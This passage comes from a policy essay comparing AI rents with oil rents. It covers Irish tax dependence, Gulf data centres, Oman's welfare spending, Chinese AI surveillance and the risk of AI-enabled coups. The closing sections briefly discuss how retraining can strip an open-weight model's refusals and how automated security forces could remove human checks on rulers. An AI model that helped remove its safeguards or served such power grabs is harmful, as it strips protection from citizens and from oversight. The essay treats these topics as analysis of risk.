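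A country can still charge a top-up tax on profits that American companies record on its own territory. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland does this and expects the higher rate to bring in 5 billion euros in 2027 and 3 billion a year in the longer term. Even if the 15 percent minimum tax covered every company, it would leave 85 percent of the profit with the owners, whereas oil governments were taking 98 percent by 1974.

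### Ireland's ten taxpayers

Ireland is the best example of a democracy that relies on taxing the mobile profits of a few foreign companies. Its standard rate on trading profits is 12.5 percent, or 15 percent for large groups since 2024. The profits come mainly from software and patents whose owners could record their earnings elsewhere. AI is the same sort of asset, though not much of the profit comes from it yet.

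Ireland collected 32.9 billion euros in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of all tax, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. This excludes one-off payments from a court case against Apple. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87 percent of the total. Ten companies paid 56 percent of it, or 18.6 billion euros, and accounted for 28,331 jobs. That is about 657,000 euros of corporation tax per job, five times what the average job paid. Corporation tax made up 24 percent of a wider measure of total tax receipts, 137 billion euros, reported in The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026).

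Tax payments are uneven even among the ten. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, estimates that three groups paid 46 percent of corporation tax in 2024 and that two technology companies paid almost 40 percent. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) names the three groups.

The Irish finance ministry treats part of this money as a windfall, meaning receipts that the domestic economy doesn't account for. It expects this windfall to be 20 billion euros in 2026. By the figures in the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026), that is about 5.5 percent of national income (measured to exclude some distortions caused by multinationals) and 13 percent of government revenue. The revenue share is well below the roughly 30 percent that Norway gets from oil, so Ireland is not a rentier state, but the windfall is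 large enough to affect Irish politics.

Irish governments have spent most of the money. Net public spending has grown by an average of 10 percent a year since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026), which reports on a warning from the Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's independent budget watchdog. In June 2026 the council calculated that the government planned to spend five of every six euros it collected in corporation tax. By October the share had risen to about six of every seven, according to The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026). Ireland has savings funds for the windfall, but the government will have to borrow to make some of the planned payments into them. Without the windfall, it would run a deficit of 11 billion euros this year, at a time of record employment.

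Revenue from other sources has meanwhile fallen to a historically low share of national income, mainly because taxes on consumption bring in less. The rentier effect predicts more spending and lighter taxes. It also predicts that citizens stop making demands, which doesn't fit. Much of the extra money went on overruns in areas such as health, where the public demands a great deal. The two main governing parties kept power in the November 2024 election, weeks after a generous budget, but their combined share of the vote hardly changed from 2020. The council still criticizes the government publicly, and the Department of Finance itself published a paper on the risks of depending on so few taxpayers, which it announced in *Corporation tax strong to end November*.

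The more worrying evidence concerns the companies' influence on the government. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to 13 billion euros in back taxes from Apple. Ireland joined Apple in fighting the order for eight years, until the EU's highest court ruled against them in September 2024. A government that depends on a few companies can have good financial reasons to refuse their money if it expects to earn more by keeping its reputation as a safe place for profits.

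Ireland's corporate tax receipts also depend on decisions made in Washington. They grew partly because multinationals moved profits to Irish subsidiaries from places such as the Cayman Islands, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax receipts hit €156bn* (2025). Another change in the rules could move those profits again. Warnings that receipts would fall have so far been wrong about the timing. Receipts rose 17 percent in 2025 even though Trump had promised to bring American profits home, according to Bloomberg's *Irish Corporate Tax Intake Rises Despite Trump Reshoring Vow* (2026).

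If the money left, Ireland would face painful cuts, but it would still have a well-educated population whose income tax brings in more than corporation tax does. That makes Ireland a mild test. It shows how a democracy behaves when a windfall is added to an economy in which people work, but not what happens when the windfall is nearly the whole economy.

### Countries without AI rents

Japan imports nearly all its oil and still became rich, because it could pay for the oil with cars and electronics that its people made. Most countries without oil also pay for it with what their people produce. They pay rent to the oil exporters, but their governments can still tax wages and have good reason to want productive citizens.

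Under full automation, a country without AI companies, chips or data centres could lose the wages its people live on. Suppose its workers earn 60 in total, and AI from abroad replaces all of them. If competing suppliers charge 20 for the same work, the country sends 20 abroad and keeps 40 as lower prices or higher profits for local businesses. If a single supplier can charge 55, the country keeps only 5. Competition between AI companies would therefore be the country's best protection, although it would ruin a government that depends on AI rents.

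Even the cheap version causes two problems. The workers who earned the 60 have lost all of it, and most of the gain may go to other people unless the government taxes and redistributes it. The country also has to earn the 20 abroad, and it can no longer do that by selling goods or services that depend on cheap or skilled labor. It would need something AI can't replace, such as farmland, beaches, copper, or shares in foreign companies. Some of these countries might then become ordinary resource states, with the political problems oil states already have.

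A country with nothing scarce to sell would depend on aid. Its government would be poor, would not rely on its citizens' work, and would answer mainly to whoever sent the money, perhaps a foreign state or an AI company. This seems worse than Kuwait's position, since Kuwait's rulers could at least afford to be generous.

Open-weight models would help, but a country would still need chips and electricity, as well as robots for full automation. If competition kept hardware cheap, however, even a modest economy could buy enough to meet many of its people's needs. The bleak outcome therefore depends on scarcity or market power somewhere in the supply chain, as well as on automation.

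### Chips that need a foreign licence

The Gulf monarchies are trying to avoid this position by using oil money and cheap energy to build data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that is supposed to reach five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, with OpenAI among its first users. The chips need American export licences. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

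In 1973 Arab governments decided which countries could buy their oil. Owners of data centres that run on American chips have less freedom to choose their customers, because Washington sets the export controls on those chips. In April 2026 the controls generally allowed Chinese companies to rent the chips outside China, according to Epoch AI, but Washington can tighten them. Data-centre owners in Malaysia or the Gulf could therefore lose customers because of a decision their own governments didn't make.

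American control is far from complete. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 top-grade chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. China also makes its own chips, though Epoch AI expects Huawei, its main supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A large country can work around the restrictions at considerable cost, but a small one whose budget depends on renting out American chips probably can't.

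War is another risk. After fighting with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis could slow data centre construction and interrupt Gulf investment in AI. The Gulf states' AI income may therefore be less secure than the oil income it is meant to replace.

### Whether mobility restrains rulers

Some political theories imply that AI should do less political damage than oil because AI rents are more mobile. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that a government that wants revenue has to offer more to people who can move their wealth, such as merchants, than to landowners, whose fields it can seize. Carles Boix extended the idea to democracy in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003). Owners of mobile wealth have less reason to resist elections, because poor voters can't tax them heavily without driving the wealth away. Oil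 wealth can't move, so those who hold it have more reason to fight to keep control of the state.

The problem is that the bargain is with the owners. In the cases these theories explain best, merchants and manufacturers wanted courts, roads and skilled workers, which also benefited other people. An AI company also wants reliable courts, but it may care much more about electricity and low taxes than about schools. Ireland offered Apple a low tax bill and eight years of legal support, and it would have had its courts and elections anyway.

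In most countries, the mobility of AI rents is more likely to deprive the government of revenue than to restrain it on behalf of its citizens. That lack of revenue does protect citizens from the kind of rule that oil money supports. But if wages disappear as well, the government also can't pay for pensions or hospitals, and its lack of money gives citizens no influence over it.

The United States is in a different position, because its companies can't easily leave. American tax law applies to them even abroad, most of their computers and staff are in the country, and the government can use export controls to stop them from taking chips or models elsewhere. If any democracy collects AI rents on the scale of an oil state, it will probably be the United States.

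## Evidence on whether AI can replace police, soldiers and officials

Every oil state has needed a large staff to govern, however rich it was. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil partly because it could replace that staff as well as bring in the money. So far, AI has taken over a good deal of surveillance and a little administration, but physical force still depends almost entirely on people.

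### Government jobs in the Gulf

Gulf rulers have spent much of their oil money on staff. About four in five working Kuwaitis have government jobs, and salaries take up more than half of Kuwait's public spending. In Saudi Arabia, about two-thirds of employed citizens worked for the state in the mid-2010s, though the share has fallen since the government began pushing private companies to hire Saudis. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Saudi Arabia spent about 7.3 percent of its GDP on the military in 2024, compared with a world average of 2.5 percent.

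These figures overstate how much labour the rulers need. Many of the jobs are a way of handing out oil money, and a clerk with little to do still has a reason to support the government that pays her. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the sultan of Oman promised 50,000 new jobs, and the Saudi king announced 60,000 in the interior ministry, which runs the police. A Gulf ruler might therefore keep the clerk even if software could do her work.

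In the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of residents and do most of the work. The two economies hardly need citizens' labour, yet citizens live well. That is mildly encouraging about full automation, although these countries have few citizens to support. The foreigners show that being useful isn't enough to make people powerful. Both economies would stop without them, but they have almost no political rights, and the governments can deport those who organize strikes.

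Gulf rulers also hire foreigners to protect them. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) recalls in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreign soldiers to put down revolts. Foreign soldiers have fewer ties to a local crowd, so they are less likely to take its side. A ruler might want armed machines for the same reason.

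### Why Oman built schools

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per person, and both were very poor when their long-serving autocrats took over in the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares the two countries to examine why only some oil states are generous.

| Deaths per thousand live births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman (children) | 159 | 9 | 32 |
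| Equatorial Guinea (infants) | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog think that rulers with oil will normally keep most of the money for themselves and a small circle, but become generous when an organized movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. Oil makes this generosity easier because the ruler can pay for schools and soldiers at the same time. Their evidence comes from Oman's history and from statistics on many countries. They do not examine Equatorial Guinea closely, so its contrast with Oman only illustrates the theory.

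Oman had oil income for several years before most of its people saw any benefit. In 1968, Sultan Said spent 75 percent of the budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. In terms of the school condition, he thought S was negative.

By then, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had turned into a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. In 1969 another group began organizing in the rest of Oman. After it attacked the army there, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed his father in July 1970 with British support. Qaboos believed that development would prevent a revolution, so for him S was positive and large. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Military spending also grew, and in 1975 it took 45 percent of a budget of more than 500 million rials, which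 is over ten times what the whole government had spent in the year of the coup. The army defeated the rebels by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog then looked at other oil-rich countries where such a movement had become a serious threat, and estimated what would have happened without it. They used a version of the synthetic comparison that Masi and Ricciuti used for oil discoveries. Over the 15 years after the threat appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated without the threat, and access to health care and education was more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. Welfare did not consistently improve when the rebels wanted to secede, or when the country had no oil.

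The pattern held for left-wing movements but not for the small number of religious and far-right ones, which suggests that what rebels demand may matter as much as how dangerous they are. Repression also increased after these threats, so rulers were not choosing welfare instead of force.

### What happens to generosity when the threat is gone

Oman's left-wing movements had practically disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has kept providing schools and clinics ever since. So even if fear of revolution made Qaboos generous, Oman is evidence against the idea that AI might make future rulers less generous by removing that fear. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around.

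That explanation still depends on rulers fearing opposition, and AI could reduce that fear too. A rich ruler might keep the schools open anyway, out of habit or pride, because he doesn't need the money that closing them would save. The danger is probably greater in countries that don't have decent schools yet, because AI could remove the fear that might otherwise have led a ruler to build them.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from China. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that a dictator who doesn't know who his opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content. Once surveillance identifies them, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times, and the 2021 journal version reports that surveillance led to more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists and fewer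 public goods.

This is what one would expect if rulers' generosity depends on their fear of unrest. The technology was also much more primitive than today's. But county officials answer to superiors in Beijing, who judge them on keeping order and can replace them, so they may have cut services for reasons that don't apply to a national ruler.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees, one for every 180 residents, and nearly twice as many informers. Somebody had to listen to each recorded call and read each opened letter, but AI can now do much of this work.

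The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper matches 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people.

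Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after an outbreak of unrest. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. Cities with a lot of it might have more protests than other cities because police bought more where they expected trouble.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. Weather affects how many people go out to protest, and the local police can't control it. The researchers combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day to predict the amount of unrest in each prefecture (an administrative area about the size of a large city and its surroundings). They then checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

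Good weather for protests had a quarter less effect on the number of incidents in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI, roughly the difference between an average buyer and a fairly heavy one. Weather that would normally have added eight incidents added about six. Where police had bought both more AI and more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because nobody could watch all the footage.

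AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that prefectures with AI were just better governed. But the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so police who bought AI may also have changed their methods in other ways. The estimate for AI without cameras is also fairly uncertain. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

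They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI. A larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs, and a smaller share went on patrol. This is early evidence of AI replacing people through whom a government rules, but it covers only recruitment, and a department that hires fewer people can still grow. The software also created work for people who could interpret its output. The data end before large language models arrived. These models can read reports and compare files themselves, so the desk jobs may be less secure than they looked.

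### False alarms

Identifying a known person in a crowd is easier than predicting who will become a dissident. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that prediction will keep failing because dissidents are rare. In their example, a system with 99 percent accuracy scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would find nearly all ten, but it would also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a threat.

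The police can make the system stricter, but then it misses more of the people they are looking for. The second row below uses invented numbers for a stricter setting.

| Setting | Threats found | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 99% of threats and 1% of others | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Flags 50% of threats and 0.01% of others | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Punishing innocent people creates new opponents and teaches everyone that obedience won't keep them safe, while missing real opponents lets them organize. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and conclude that no amount of computing power can solve it.

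There will always be a trade-off, but better technology can make it much less severe. Suppose an analyst needs half a day to check each flagged person. Checking 10,000 people would take 5,000 working days, or more than 20 analysts for a year. An AI system could do the checking instead, at little cost. If it cleared 99 percent of the innocent people, about 100 people would remain for humans to investigate. This works only if the second check uses information the first one didn't have, since otherwise it would repeat the same mistakes.

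A ruler may also not care much about false alarms. In Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, police used a platform that combined personal data and flagged people as suspicious. According to Chinese government documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and officials sent over 15,000 of them to re-education camps. Most were almost certainly not dangerous. The risk of false alarms restrains a government that worries about a backlash, but the Chinese government had enough police in Xinjiang to suppress one.

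Bad data could be harder to fix. Frightened people hide what they think, so a repressive government has less honest information to train its AI on. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with data on Chinese censorship, in work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). AI censored less accurately where there had been more past censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people started to reveal their real opinions. Adding more data didn't easily fix this. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that officials also distort the data, by hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerating it when their superiors want vigilance.

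A government's opponents can also use AI. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, a discussion with Rory Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts compared AI with social media. People had expected social media to spread democracy, but governments also learned to use it for repression. She expects AI to help both democracy and repression too. But a government has an advantage in surveillance that it doesn't have in publishing, because it controls police files, street cameras and often the phone network.

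### Officials who can refuse

An official who disagrees with an order can delay it, leak it or apply it leniently. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues treat this as one way people keep a state responsive to human needs. If AI systems drafted the rules, processed the applications and decided the appeals, the state would lose the judgment of people who have to live under those rules. Kulveit and colleagues worry that political leaders might also lose control, because they would find it harder to understand how their own government worked.

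Most of the evidence so far is about AI helping officials, not replacing them. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for tasks such as drafting and summarizing. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the assistant and found no firm evidence that its staff had become more productive. Today's AI can complete much longer tasks without help, so these trials probably understate what it could now do in a government office.

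Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both are promises from politicians who want to look modern, but the Emirati plan is still worth watching because an oil monarchy would be trying to do without the staff that oil monarchies have always had.

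Even simple software can remove a useful human check. In 2016 Australia automated a scheme, later known as "robodebt", that estimated people's incomes and demanded repayment of welfare benefits. Staff had previously investigated such cases. Some complained that the new debts were wrong, but their approval was no longer needed for each one. By the time legal challenges and press reporting ended the scheme in 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people.

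Having a person check an AI's output doesn't guarantee much either. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, number-plate cameras in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. Contrary to their expectations, they found the features that make abuse easier in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. One of these features was that the people who were supposed to check the AI's output often didn't do so properly. But democracies can still change course. Amsterdam, for instance, dropped one of the six, a system for selecting welfare applications for investigation, after a trial showed it was biased.

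AI can also weaken officials without replacing them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians don't see everything they do. By combining records that were once kept in separate systems, AI helps leaders find and punish officials they consider disloyal. Officials who expect this will be more hesitant to leak documents or deliberately lose files.

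China's "Zero Trust" anti-corruption system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. According to Gunitsky, local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was monitoring. The officials could resist because the government still needed them, and they would lose that protection if AI could also do their jobs.

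### The last mile

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance doesn't enforce anything, and that autocrats still depend on enforcers who can shirk, disobey or defect. In August 2024, for example, commanders in Bangladesh decided that their troops would not fire on protesters defying a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country the next day.

Iran shows that a government with AI surveillance still needs people to suppress protests, but also that those people cannot be counted on to refuse. The government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the cameras did not prevent the protests of January 2026, when millions of people marched in all 31 provinces. The regime survived because enough of its forces obeyed and used live ammunition, and because foreign militias helped them.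 The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Armies have automated parts of their work. In Ukraine, drones now cause most of the casualties on both sides, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Yet Ukraine still has hundreds of thousands of soldiers and is short of infantry, because drones are better at destroying a position than holding it. People also have to build, supply, repair and usually steer the machines.

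AI has gone further in choosing targets. Another of the six systems that Sania and colleagues examined is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military replied that analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person still approved the strikes but often had little time to find a reason not to.

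Controlling a protest also takes different abilities from fighting a war. A ruler who wants to clear a square without a massacre needs police who can push people back, arrest some of them and let the others go home. Drones are of limited use for this, and police robots so far mostly carry cameras or deal with bombs. Progress in robotics could change that, but AI has replaced the fewest people in this kind of work.

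However, some punishments need hardly any force. In 2022, customers of several failing rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan planned to protest. Officials reportedly turned the customers' phone health codes red, as if they might have covid, so that they couldn't travel. A government can also freeze a bank account or cancel a passport by changing a record. For a household that lives entirely on payments from the state, stopping the payments would be a severe punishment, and the government could do it without sending anyone to the house. The last-mile argument is therefore weakest in the case that matters most here, a country where AI has replaced workers and the government pays everyone. But if the government stopped paying too many people at once, they would have little to lose by protesting, and it would need force again.

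### Rulers with a small staff

A ruler can benefit from AI without replacing every enforcer. Suppose he spends 2 billion dollars a year on 100,000 police at 20,000 dollars each. If AI allowed 10,000 to do the same work, and the machines cost half the budget, he could pay each of them 100,000 dollars and keep only the ones he trusted most. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that a smaller winning coalition is cheaper to satisfy with private rewards. But the ruler would also depend ten times as much on each of the remaining police.

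Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on leaders. They have always needed many people to cooperate in order to seize power or keep it illegally, and those people could refuse. A leader who could rely on AI instead would not need them. The argument applies to elected leaders as well as dictators, and it doesn't depend on where the government gets its money. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about security forces without assuming that anyone is plotting. A government might automate its police and army to save money or compete with rivals, and later find that protests no longer worried it.

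Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that AI can free rulers from depending on people. Engineers have to maintain the AI, and the ruler can't judge their work. They could hide a warning, delay an alert or let a recognition system fail on the day of a coup. He compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes chose the next emperor. After IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them by offering subsidized mortgages and exempting them from the draft.

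The need for engineers constrains a ruler, but it does little to protect anyone else. A few hundred well-paid engineers have less in common with the public than an army of conscripts does, and they might use their leverage only for themselves. The constraint may also be temporary. AI already writes and repairs a great deal of software, and the more it can maintain itself, the fewer engineers a ruler will need.

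### AI that refuses orders

The AI itself might refuse abusive orders. Developers already train models to refuse some harmful requests, and they could train them to refuse orders to attack peaceful protesters or ignore a court. In one way, such a model might be more dependable than a soldier, who may obey an order he hates because he fears for his family.

Soldiers decide individually whether to obey, so a general can never be sure how many will. Copies of one model will mostly behave alike, so an order that works on one will probably work on ten thousand. Whoever controls the model can also retrain it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of extra training can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a ruler wouldn't need any company's permission. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers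 has more control, although Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, had no technical way to enforce its restrictions.

Most autocracies will probably have to rent their most advanced AI from abroad. Gunitsky notes that American companies are due to operate the large data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026, the US government showed that it can cut foreigners off from American models. An Emirati ruler who automated his government with these models would depend on US goodwill. The US government might refuse to help him suppress a revolt, but it would decide according to its own interests, and the Emirati public would have no say.

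The American government doesn't have this problem, since the companies are under its jurisdiction. If it automated its security forces, its citizens would have to rely on courts, Congress and whatever limits the developers had built into the models. Those limits would be of little use without legal protection, because a president who wanted to break the law would have a strong reason to have them removed.

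The check that soldiers provide could also weaken long before machines replace them. The commanders in Bangladesh discussed their orders with each other before they refused. Officers who thought AI was monitoring their calls, messages and meetings might each want to refuse but be afraid to ask whether the others agreed.
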